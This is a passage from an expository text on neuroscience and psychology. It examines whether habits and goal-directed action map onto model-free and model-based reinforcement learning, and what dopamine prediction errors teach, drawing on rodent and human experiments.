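Many of these studies have a logical flaw. Experimenters infer a habit when devaluing the reward doesn't change behaviour, but behaviour can also stay the same because the person still wants the reward, has forgotten which action earns it or has misunderstood the instructions. A badly designed test can therefore make behaviour look habitual when it isn't.

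This may have happened with the snack task. The two groups that repeated it after de Wit found that, after only one day of training, most people did not press less for the snack they had filled up on. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training has no further effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds worth real money, then announced that one of the two would cost money. Of their 107 participants, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three.

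Training length again had no significant effect on sensitivity to devaluation. Of the 107 people tested, 71 cut back strongly on the devalued item, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. Strong cutbacks were more common after long training (40 of 52 people) than after short training (31 of 55), the reverse of what habit theory predicts. Apparent habits were more common among people who still rated the devalued item as relatively pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. The correlations were modest, between 0.2 and 0.32, so weak devaluation probably does not explain every apparent habit. The scoring also misclassified a few people as insensitive who never pressed for the item after devaluation. They had pressed so little during training that their pressing could hardly fall.

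Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, defend the idea that some people form habits quickly. They classed 53 of 108 people as habitual after a single session in a brain scanner. Before the main test, the researchers let participants choose freely between a coin that had lost its value and one that had not, and excluded those who chose badly. Activity during training in the posterior putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum, predicted who would count as habitual with about 63 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole group. However, people who could recall which swipe earned which coin were more likely to count as goal-directed, so some of the "habitual" people may have been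 trying to get the right coin but using the wrong swipe. Forgetting is a risk in long experiments. In Rafei's devaluation task, participants correctly matched pictures to rewards 93 per cent of the time in the first session but only 79 per cent in the last.

Tests that change what an action does, instead of what its outcome is worth, have a similar problem. Molinero and colleagues ran three experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 students. Each second, pressing a key had a 60 per cent chance of earning coins, and not pressing earned nothing. In the first and third experiments, the students practised with one shape on the screen for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for only six. Then the rule changed so that not pressing earned coins 90 per cent of the time, while pressing still earned them 60 per cent of the time.

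In the largest experiment, students' pressing fell from 91 per cent of seconds to 40 per cent with the heavily practised shape and 38 per cent with the other. Across the three experiments, the results were between 2.6 and 7.1 times as likely if extra practice made no difference as if it made pressing more habitual. Students who kept pressing were more likely to believe that pressing still brought coins, so they may have been pressing to get coins because of a mistaken belief.

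People may still form habits. Molinero and colleagues suspect that their test was not sensitive enough to detect habits formed in three days, and finding no effect of training is no more conclusive than finding no effect of devaluation. The better experiments test for behaviour that a habit should produce. In Hardwick's task, a habit should make people press one particular wrong key. In the mouse experiment, a habit should make well-trained animals press more than others even when pressing loses them drinks, and they did.

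In the mouse experiment, silencing the dorsolateral striatum made well-trained animals sensitive to devaluation again, so the devaluation test works on them too. They could therefore still tell the flavours apart and still knew which one the lever produced, but the extra days of reward had stopped that knowledge from controlling what they did.

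## Are habits and goals the same thing as model-free and model-based learning?

Psychologists' distinction between goal-directed actions and habits looks much like computer scientists' distinction between model-based and model-free learning. If the two distinctions are the same, the dopamine error trains habits, and goal-directed action comes from another kind of learning. That would undermine the premise that dopamine learning made animals goal-directed. Since 2005, many neuroscientists have worked on the assumption that the distinctions are the same, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

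### Stored values and search

The proposal comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They suggest that the brain has two controllers that learn side by side. One is a temporal-difference (TD) learner, which they place in the dorsolateral striatum. For each action in each situation, it stores a single estimate of the future reward. The other, which they place in the prefrontal cortex and connected areas, learns which situation follows each action and what reward comes at the end. When the animal must choose, this controller calculates the value of each action by working through the possible sequences of actions and outcomes, a method known as tree search.

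Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to the tray to eat a pellet worth 1, with no discounting. The search controller represents that pressing puts a pellet in the tray, that going to the tray then leads to eating, and that eating is worth 1. The caching controller stores only a value of 1 for pressing and a value of 1 for going to the tray after a pellet drops.

The rat now falls ill after eating pellets away from the lever, so eating them is worth 0. Searching the same branches now gives pressing a value of 0 as well. The cached value of pressing is still 1, because the rat has not pressed the lever since falling ill. The cached value falls during the unrewarded test, but no faster than in a rat that still likes pellets.

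### Choosing the less uncertain estimate

Search would always be the better method if it took no effort and made no mistakes. But a long chain of steps takes time and memory, so an animal has to take shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches. Daw, Niv and Dayan represent the resulting mistakes as noise that grows with every step of the search. Caching avoids this noise because it only looks up a number. But it makes poor use of experience, because information about a reward takes several trials to reach the earliest actions, and by then the world may have changed.

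They propose that each controller represents its estimate of an action's value as a probability distribution, and that the brain uses the less uncertain estimate, the one with the smaller variance. Early in training, the variance might be 0.02 for search and 0.04 for caching, so the rat plans. After a hundred rewards, the variance for caching might have fallen to 0.005 while noise keeps the variance for search at 0.01, so the rat acts from habit. This uncertainty is about the odds of reward, so a rat that knows a lever produces a reward exactly half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of each press.

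In simulations, the theory reproduced the shift to habit with long training. It also reproduced the finding that rats with two actions and two foods stay goal-directed, because they get less experience with each action and caching needs more experience than search does. Going to the tray also stayed goal-directed after long training in the simulations, because search needs only one step to evaluate it.

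The evidence for the third pattern is thin. In the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan cite, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled three groups of rats. Balleine and colleagues' work also suggests that a Pavlovian process controls the action closest to the food. The theory divides behaviour into separate trials, so it does not represent how often an animal presses and does not address the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

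Daw, Niv and Dayan's account makes a prediction that could count against it. The usual explanation of incentive learning is that rats have to taste a devalued food again to learn its new value. They suggest instead that tasting reduces the uncertainty in the search controller's existing estimate of that value, which allows this controller to guide behaviour in place of the caching system. If so, a rat with a damaged caching system should not need to taste the food again, whereas on the usual explanation it still would.

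### A devaluation test on every trial

Devaluation typically gives researchers one short test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, which poses a similar problem repeatedly. Researchers have since given versions of it to mice, monkeys, recurrent networks and language models.

A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink pair of options on 70 per cent of trials and a blue pair on 30 per cent. Symbol B reverses these percentages. The person then picks one option from the pair and either wins a coin or gets nothing. Each option's chance of paying out drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person has to keep learning.

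Suppose the person picks A, lands on blue by the rare route, and wins a coin. A model-free learner that credits the first choice with the final reward becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of blue's value and becomes more likely to switch to B, because B leads to blue more often than A does.

With numbers, let both pairs start with a value of 0.5, and let the coin raise blue to 0.7. The model-free learner also raises A from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.5. The model-based learner calculates:

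- A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The two learners also disagree when a rare transition ends without a coin:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, coin | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no coin | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no coin | Switch | Repeat |

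Seventeen adults did 201 trials each. On average, winning a coin made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based learner. In a model that blended both kinds of value, the median weight was 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. The reward effect was positive in 14 of the 17 people and the model-based effect in 10, with seven showing both.

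### A mixed signal in the striatum

Participants did the task in a scanner that tracked blood oxygen, a rough measure of local brain activity. Activity in the ventral striatum followed model-free prediction errors, but Daw and colleagues could describe it better by adding model-based predictions. These predictions contributed more to the signal in people whose choices were more model-based. If the striatum held a pure TD learner, its activity should have followed model-free errors alone, even in people whose choices were partly model-based.

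Planning of this kind does not need such an error, because it depends on learning what leads to what, not how much total reward to expect. Daw and colleagues suggest that the error might instead train the model-free controller. If the expectations came from evaluations made by planning, the resulting errors could strengthen the actions that planning favours, until the animal performs them as a habit, using a stored plan instead of planning again.

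The scanner result is weak evidence about dopamine, however, because blood oxygen in the striatum also reflects local activity and input from the cortex. Daw and colleagues warn that the model-based part of the signal may come from the cortex. Critics have since argued that the analysis was flawed and that a more suitable one leaves no sign of model-free errors in this region. Recording from single neurons avoids the blood-oxygen problem. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Miranda, Butler and colleagues did this in monkeys performing the two-step task. They found model-based signals especially in the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the caudate, which is part of the striatum.

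### Imitations in both directions

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that some model-free strategies produce choices in this task that look model-based. One such strategy is to pick B if the last rewards came from blue and A if they came from pink. Ordinary reinforcement can teach this strategy because it earns rewards over many trials. The learner switches after a coin reached by the rare route, as a planner would, but the recent rewards from blue trigger the choice of B just as a light might trigger a lever press.

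The rules work only while B usually leads to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* therefore uses a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, a learner following the old rules goes to the wrong place, whereas a planner only has to update its knowledge of the transitions. In the original task the transitions never change, so some of the behaviour scored as model-based may come from well-practised rules.

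The original task also gives people little reason to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations of the task in which model-based learners earn no more than model-free ones. In the worked example, choosing B instead of A is worth only 0.08 of a coin. A low model-based score may therefore mean that a person saw no point in the effort. Akam and colleagues explain that the task needs chance events to distinguish the strategies, but more chance makes careful planning less useful.

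The opposite mistake, taking model-based behaviour for habit, may be more common. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, came across it by accident. They had designed a two-step task to study habits and found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning could explain. In their essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall concluding that the participants had misunderstood the task. So they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story that gave a physical cause for each event. In one version, people played musicians who travelled to one of two mountains and earned coins from genies. With these instructions, people's choices were almost entirely model-based.

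Feher da Silva and Hare explain the earlier results by proposing that many people had been planning with a wrong model. For example, someone who believes that symbol A brings luck at the second stage will pick A again after any win, whether the transition was common or rare, and the standard analysis will count that choice as model-free. They confirmed by simulation that learners with mistaken models can look like a mixture of the two systems, and found signs of such mistakes in other researchers' published data.

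Another group repeated the experiment and got a less extreme result. *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023) confirms that the better instructions made people more model-based, but some effect of reward remained. That effect was larger when conditions favoured links between a stimulus and a particular movement, for instance when each option stayed in the same place on the screen. Misunderstanding probably accounts for much, but perhaps not all, of the apparent model-free learning in the original task.

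Model-free scores have not agreed with older tests of habit, although they should if they measure habit. In 2015, Gillan and colleagues gave people both the two-step task and a devaluation test, and the model-free score did not predict who would keep working for a devalued outcome. In the same year, Economides and colleagues found that longer training on the two-step task made people more model-based, whereas longer training is supposed to produce habits. Practice may have helped people understand the task, but researchers still cannot assume that a high model-free score and a failed devaluation test are signs of the same thing.

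### More than two ingredients

In 2020, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued that dividing learning into model-free and model-based systems hides its other components. For example, both kinds of learner need a way to decide what counts as a situation or an action, and memory and attention affect both. A researcher who uses only two categories will attribute the effects of these components to one or the other.

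Short-term memory can produce behaviour that looks just like an increase in cached value. Someone who remembers that the left key was correct for a picture a moment ago will press it again, as they would if the key's cached value had risen. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people doing tasks that let her separate these contributions. The best explanation combined a fast process based on working memory with a slow, habit-like process that forms associations, and neither was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

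Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) raised similar doubts using a different method. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, they replaced individual parts of a conventional learning model with artificial neural networks, which could take whatever form best fitted people's choices. To predict those choices well, they needed several flexible memories of past events, not just a reward prediction that a learner updates a little after each trial. This is evidence against the idea that people choose using simple cached values, but not against TD errors in dopamine neurons, which neither project measured.

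### A prediction that is neither a habit nor a plan

The successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow another, does not fit either side of the division. Its formula is

V = Mw

M is a table of these expectations, discounted for delay, with a row for each situation the animal might be in and a column for each one it might reach later. The list w gives the present worth of each situation. A situation's value is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the matching entry in w.

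Suppose that in a maze, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds 10 pellets. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds 1 pellet. With a discount factor of 0.9, the row for room 1 has 0.81 under room 5, and the row for room 2 has 0.81 under room 6. Room 1 is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and room 2 is worth 0.81.

The experimenters can now change the maze in two ways:

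- **They swap the food.** They put the rat directly into rooms 5 and 6, where it finds one pellet and then ten. The two entries in w change, and the rat immediately values room 1 at 0.81 and room 2 at 8.1. It should prefer room 2, and it does.
- **They swap the doors.** They put the rat into rooms 3 and 4, and it finds that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The rows for rooms 3 and 4 change, but those for rooms 1 and 2 do not, because the rat has not been there since. It still values room 1 at 8.1 and makes the wrong choice.

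A rat using tree search would choose correctly both times, while one with only cached values would choose wrongly both times. Devaluing a food is a change of the first kind, so passing a devaluation test does not prove planning. The original two-step task does not prove planning either, because a learner with successor predictions would store 0.7 for the path from B to blue and 0.3 for the path from A to blue, and would arrive at the same 0.64 and 0.56 as the planner.

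An animal can learn M with a rule almost identical to TD learning, except that visits replace reward in the error equation. The learner compares the visits it expected with the visit it has just made plus the discounted visits it now expects. Learning from temporal-difference errors can therefore produce behaviour that passes psychologists' main test for goals. But these errors are about situations, and each column of the table has its own, so a single reward signal could not carry them.

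### Habits without values

The mapping can also fail on the other side, if habits do not consist of cached values. In *Habits without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig propose that a habit grows because the animal repeats an action in a situation, whether or not reward follows. The strength of the habit, H, changes like this:

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action available in that situation. With a learning rate α of 0.1, a rat that always presses when it sees the lever has a habit strength of 0.1 after one press, about 0.65 after ten and more than 0.99 after fifty. The equation has no term for reward, so a pellet strengthens the habit only indirectly. A second, value-based controller makes the rat press to get the pellet, and the pressing builds the habit.

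Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig in effect explain habits by Thorndike's law of exercise, without his law of effect. Their theory accounts for the failure to respond to devaluation even more simply than caching does, because in their theory habits never depended on the food. It also explains why well-trained animals are slow to adjust when an action no longer affects the outcome.

Some of the human data fit the new theory. In the 2011 two-step experiment, people tended to repeat their last first-stage choice whether or not it had been rewarded, in addition to the effects of reward and planning. Researchers usually include this tendency in their models as a nuisance variable, but under that theory it may be the actual habit. The repeat of Feher da Silva and Hare's experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. When conditions favoured links between stimuli and movements, the effect of reward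 grew, which suggests that reward may strengthen such links directly.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

The term a − H in the equation is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly it was expected to do it. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this error in the tail of the striatum, the region at its rear. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. They earned water by going to a port on one side if the tones were mostly low and to a port on the other side if they were mostly high.

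Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It barely responded to the water, and it did not respond to the tones when the mouse heard them without making that movement. Several findings suggest that the signal was more than a record of movement:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle.
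- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before.
- It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the sound no longer predicted the movement.
- It did not change when the water was more or less than the mouse expected, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum did.

Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choice. The mice did not favour the matching side on the stimulated trials, but they chose it more often as the session went on. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not have this effect. The mice also did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation, as they might have if it were pleasant. Dopamine here seems to have made the mice repeat an action without making anything more valuable to them.

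Action prediction errors cannot teach the task alone. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it had always done so. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn, and one with both learned faster. Once reward had made the correct choices frequent, repetition began to strengthen them. The mice followed the same course. Switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but increasingly disrupted choices once the mice were right about 65 per cent of the time. Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying this region learned more slowly and never became as accurate as the others.

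The connection with habit still depends mostly on theory. Greenstreet and colleagues did not test whether their mice would keep choosing correctly for water they no longer wanted. The dopamine responses to threats in the same region may come from a separate group of neurons. It is reasonable to suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum also signals action prediction errors, but so far this extrapolates from one region.

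### Which side does value learning belong on?

Greenstreet and colleagues propose that reward prediction errors train goal-directed behaviour and action prediction errors train habits. This nearly reverses the 2005 mapping, in which reward prediction errors trained habits. It also suggests another explanation for why rats without normal dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation. Researchers took this result to mean that learning from reward produces habits. If dopamine in that region mainly signals actions, the rats may instead have lost the ability to form habits through repetition, and the result would be little evidence about what learning from reward produces.

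But "goal-directed" has a weaker meaning in this proposal than in Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. The value-based half of Greenstreet and colleagues' simulation is a model-free learner. It stores how good each choice has been but not that the reward was water, so it would fail a devaluation test, as a habit would. Cached values then fit neither of the psychologists' categories, because they depend on reward, unlike pure repetition, but don't record what the outcome was.

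An experimenter could distinguish cached values from repetition by delivering the devalued food when the rat presses the lever. A rat acting on a cached value should press less after each unpleasant pellet, while a rat that merely repeats itself should keep pressing until some other system intervenes. Neither rat would be pressing because it knew what the lever produced. Daw, Niv and Dayan called dopamine's role in the controller that does have this knowledge "wholly unresolved", and reclassifying reward prediction errors as part of value-based control does not resolve it.

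## Where do an animal's knowledge of consequences and its goals come from?

A rat that passes a devaluation test knows what outcome its action produces and acts on that outcome's current value. According to the argument from dopamine, both the knowledge and the value come from reinforcement. If so, animals should struggle to learn what leads to what without rewards, and they should not suddenly want something they have only ever disliked. Experiments have tested both predictions.

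### Learning a maze without food

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported that rats learn their way through a maze even when there is no food in it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik followed this up in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions, each with one correct turn and one dead end. Hungry rats ran through it once a day. One group always found food at the end, a second group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11 onwards. Until then, the third group entered dead ends about as often as the rats that never found food. On day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the start.

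Tolman concluded that these rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

A simple temporal-difference (TD) learner could not do the same. Without reward its errors are all zero, so it would learn nothing from ten days in the maze. After the first meal, value would spread back by about one junction a day and take about two weeks to reach the first junction. Some versions of the algorithm keep a fading memory of recent steps and can credit a whole run at once, but they would also credit the many wrong turns in the day 11 run.

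However, the rats may have received rewards other than food. Exploring may be rewarding in itself, and so may returning to the home cage after a run. Even the rats that never found food improved a little. Reinforcement by these small rewards could have taught the rats the correct turns, and food may only have given them a reason to hurry. To rule this out, experimenters needed a task in which they controlled everything the animal could learn.

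### Linking two neutral cues

Sensory preconditioning is such a task. It has three steps:

1. **Pair neutral cues.** A rat hears sound A and then sound B, several times. It also hears sound C followed by sound D. No food appears.
2. **Give one cue a meaning.** Sound B now comes before food, and sound D comes before nothing.
3. **Test.** The rat hears A and C on their own, without food. It spends more time at the food port during A than during C.

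The rat never received food after A. When it learned that B follows A, B had no value either, so there was no reward prediction error to learn from. The order of the steps is essential because if B had already predicted food when the rat heard A before it, ordinary TD learning could have passed B's value to A, as in second-order conditioning.

The rat's response to A also depends on whether it still wants the food. The rat seems to combine two facts it learned at different times, that A leads to B and that B leads to food.

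### Dopamine without reward

*Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (Sharpe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) found that dopamine plays a part in the first step, which it should not do if it carried only reward prediction errors. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the moment one neutral cue gave way to the next prevented rats from linking the two. When the neurons were stimulated at that moment, rats learned a link that they would not otherwise have learned.

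That experiment did not test whether the stimulation had also made the first cue valuable. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, therefore repeated the design with a test of value. Sixteen rats first learned that a visual cue, A, came before a sound, X. Then a new sound, C, accompanied A, and X followed as before. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C, as in Kamin's blocking effect. In eight rats, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine neurons for one second as X began. The other eight received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein.

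After the rats learned that X predicted food, the stimulated rats looked for food more during C than during a comparison sound, D, which they had heard just as often but with the stimulation between trials. The other rats responded to C and D alike. So the dopamine burst had helped the stimulated rats learn that C leads to X.

To find out whether C had also gained value, the researchers let the rats press a lever to hear it. Rats will work in this way for a cue that has predicted food, even after the food itself has lost its appeal, which makes the test a good measure of cached value. The rats pressed for X but no more for C than for D. Yet the same rats pressed a lever to receive the stimulation itself, so the stimulation was certainly strong enough to affect behaviour. (This does not show that they wanted dopamine. Stimulation that simply reinforced the last press would look the same.)

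Eight stimulated trials may be too few to build up much value, so a second experiment used a simpler design and 28 rats. In sensory preconditioning, too many pairings weaken the effect. Rats respond less to A after 48 pairings than after the usual 12, perhaps because they come to treat "B after A" and "B alone" as different events. If dopamine speeds up the learning of links, stimulation during 12 pairings should also make rats respond less to A, whereas if dopamine adds value, they should respond more. The stimulated rats stopped distinguishing A from C, which fits faster learning of links. The stimulation could also have disrupted learning, but the first experiment makes that less likely.

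### Could value have reached the cue by another route?

Critics of this work suggested that in the second step of sensory preconditioning, B might remind the rat of A just as the food arrives. The food's value could then attach directly to A, even though A is absent. Psychologists call this mediated learning. If it happens, A has an ordinary cached value, and the task does not cleanly test knowledge without value.

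*Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) tested this with the lever. Twenty-two rats went through the three steps without any stimulation. They pressed for B, which had come directly before food, but not for A, although they went to the food port when they heard A. Another 15 rats had the same training in a different order, learning first that B predicted food and then that A came before B. These rats did press for A. The lever test can therefore detect value in a cue one step removed from food, but it detected none in the preconditioned cue.

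The result doesn't rule out mediated learning altogether, because B might still have helped the rats connect A with the food without giving A any value. The result is also a problem for the view that rats infer A's worth from what they know. We might expect a rat that anticipates food when it hears A to work to hear A, but these rats did not. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that A does not automatically call up the value of the food. The rats knew which events follow which, but going to a food port is a much simpler use of that knowledge than choosing an action for its consequences. The old maze experiments are stronger evidence of such choice, because there the rats used what they had learned to choose their turns.

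### A prediction error about neutral events

Artificial stimulation shows what dopamine can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded natural dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while 14 rats learned the cue pairs A–B and C–D. At first, every cue triggered a burst of dopamine. All the bursts shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signalled novelty, but those to the second cue in each pair shrank faster and further.

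When the researchers reversed the order in five more rats, playing B before A and D before C, the dopamine bursts to B and D returned at once. B and D were as familiar as before, so novelty cannot explain the change. In six other rats, the researchers swapped the pairs, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, but more slowly, over one to three seconds. The rats must have expected a particular second sound, not just any sound.

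In the final test, rats looked for food more during A than during C, but their dopamine responses to the two cues were about the same. An earlier study that recorded directly from dopamine neurons had found a difference. Costa and colleagues think dopamine release may follow a different pattern from the neurons' firing.

Evidence from drugs is mixed too. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, paired a light with a tone, then paired the second cue with a mild shock. They measured learning by how much rats froze at the first cue. A drug that blocked D1 receptors while the light and tone were being paired weakened the learning, and so did one that blocked D2 receptors. A drug that blocked both had no effect, even at a high dose. If learning about neutral cues simply required dopamine, the drug that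 blocked both should have had the largest effect.

In a 2025 review of work on rats and humans, Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum argue that dopamine bursts contribute to learning about much more than value. Schoenbaum also co-authored all four rat studies by Sharpe, Costa and their colleagues, so much of the causal evidence comes from one laboratory and its collaborators. The theory is also incomplete, because a single burst cannot specify which sound has just occurred. Other circuits would have to supply the content of what the rat learns, and dopamine might only determine when the rat learns it.

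If Kahnt and Schoenbaum are right, dopamine helps to build an animal's knowledge of consequences, as the argument from dopamine requires. But it does so by responding to errors in predicting what happens next, whether or not reward is involved. In ANCCR, the theory in which animals look back from important events to their causes, dopamine also helps animals learn about the world. Neither view supports the claim that errors in predicting reward alone produce this knowledge.

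### Reward as evidence

Even when an animal does receive reward, its behaviour may change because it uses the reward as evidence about what situation it is in, rather than because of reinforcement. Similarly, people who went to work on Friday stay in bed on Saturday because they know what day it is, not because they have relearned the value of going to work.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, studied this in mice with a version of the two-step task. A mouse first chose left or right. Each choice led to one of two water ports, upper or lower, on 80 per cent of trials and to the other port on the other 20 per cent. For a while, one port might give water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. These odds later reversed, sometimes after a period in which both ports gave water half the time. The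 mice could not see which period they were in, but they could infer it from where they found water.

Suppose a mouse knows that one port is good and the other bad, but has no idea which is which. It expects water half the time at either port. It now finds water at the upper port. This is four times as likely if the upper port is the good one, so the probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The mouse's expectations become:

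- Upper port: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68
- Lower port: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The value of the lower port has fallen, although the mouse has not visited it. A learner that keeps a separate value for each port would leave the lower port's value at 0.5.

Eighteen mice completed more than 180,000 trials. After finding water at a port, they were more likely to choose the side that usually led there, even if they had reached the port by the rare route. Their choices alone could not show whether they tracked the ports separately, so the researchers looked at dopamine. After a mouse had found water at one port, its dopamine response was smaller if the next trial led to the other port. The mice had evidently inferred that if one port was good, the other was bad. In the nucleus accumbens, when a port's expected value was higher, dopamine was higher when the port lit up and lower when the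 outcome came, as it should be if it signals a reward prediction error.

The signal therefore looked like a teaching signal, and the next experiment tested whether it drove learning. In seven new mice, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials. Stimulation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice, but stimulation at the outcome, where the natural responses were largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. The data were about 21 times as likely under the hypothesis that stimulation at the outcome had no effect as under the hypothesis that it acted like water. In seven other mice, inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome also had no detectable effect, and the data favoured no effect by about 16 to 1.

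Both manipulations did affect behaviour. Mice in the first group poked their noses into a port to receive the stimulation, and they started the next trial sooner when they received it at the outcome. In a simpler task, inhibition made mice in the second group less likely to repeat their last choice. But in the two-step task, water itself still strongly influenced what the mice chose next.

### A cortex that predicts and a striatum that learns values

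To explain how dopamine could look like a teaching signal but have so little effect, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built an artificial network with two parts. The first, a recurrent network, represents the frontal cortex. It receives each event in the task and the last action, and learns to predict the next event. To predict water well, it has to keep track of which port has been delivering it. The second part represents the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. It receives the current event and the first network's activity, and learns values and actions from reward prediction errors.

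After training, the researchers froze every connection in the network, so it could no longer learn from reward in the usual way. It still switched sides when the odds changed. Each outcome altered the activity in the cortex, and the basal ganglia responded to the new activity with the choice they had learned to make in that situation.

The network also reproduced the odd effects of stimulation. The researchers treated a burst of dopamine as a positive error, which makes the network more likely to repeat what it has just done when it is in the same situation again. A burst after a left choice therefore makes it more likely to choose left. At the outcome, the network has just gone to whichever port was lit, such as the upper one. A burst then makes it more likely to go to the upper port when that port is lit, but doesn't affect whether it goes left or right at the start of the next trial.

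Reinforcement is still important in this model, because the network learned from reward prediction errors which choice suits which situation. The mice had also trained for four to six weeks before the experiments. The results show that expert mice do not need dopamine at the outcome to adjust their next choice, but they do not show how much the mice needed it to become experts.

The network is also less goal-directed than its behaviour suggests. The cortex predicts an event only after the network has chosen an action, so the network never compares the consequences of going left and going right. If water lost its value, the network would keep choosing the side that led to water until new errors had retrained it. The network gained knowledge about the world by learning to predict, but it used that knowledge only to select among habits.

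### When knowledge trains the values

The cortex in that network informs the values that the basal ganglia learn. A model published in 2026 goes further and has knowledge of the world enter the dopamine signal directly. It assumes that the brain has two estimates of value. One is the cached value that TD learning builds up slowly. The other is an inferred value, which the brain works out from what it knows about where the reward is and how far away it is. The prediction error becomes

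δ = r + γV(mixed, next) − V(cached, now)

The mixed value combines the two estimates, with equal weight in the simulations. Only the cached value is subtracted, because the error is meant to correct it.

Take a rat walking down a corridor to food worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. It has been there a few times, so it knows where the food is, but its cached values are still close to 0. The last three positions before the food have inferred values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. As the rat enters them, the errors are:

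- 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.81) = 0.36
- 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.41
- 0.9 × (0.5 × 1) = 0.45

An ordinary TD learner with the same cached values would have no error until it reached the food. In the new model, the error grows as the rat gets closer to the food, which would explain the ramps in dopamine that are hard to explain with the TD account. Each error raises a cached value towards the value implied by what the rat already knows. Once the cached values match that knowledge, the errors on the way to the food disappear.

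The ramps do behave roughly like this. In mice that ran back and forth between two rewards, the ramps appeared within a few runs, shrank over long training and returned when the experimenters swapped the larger and smaller rewards. In a maze with several routes to the same place, finding food there made the next ramp steeper even when the animal arrived by a different route. A reward at the end of one route could not have changed a cached value for another.

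In simulations, the model learned cached values faster than standard TD learning did, but only when the inferred value was left out of the second half of the equation. With inferred values in both halves, the model learned more slowly than standard TD, because it treated what it had inferred as something the cached system already predicted.

A good test of the model would be to silence the connections from the frontal cortex to dopamine neurons, which it predicts should abolish the ramps. The model does not explain how the animal acquires its map, because the simulations supply the distances to the reward. But if the model is correct, it reverses the second premise of the argument from dopamine, because in the corridor the rat's knowledge comes first and the reinforcement system uses it to learn what to value.

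### Wanting salt for the first time

Knowing where food is gives a rat no reason to go there unless it wants food. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested whether an animal has to learn to want something. Their rats learned that one lever sliding out of the wall was followed by a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth, and another by a squirt of water much saltier than the sea. The rats soon approached the sugar lever and avoided the salt lever.

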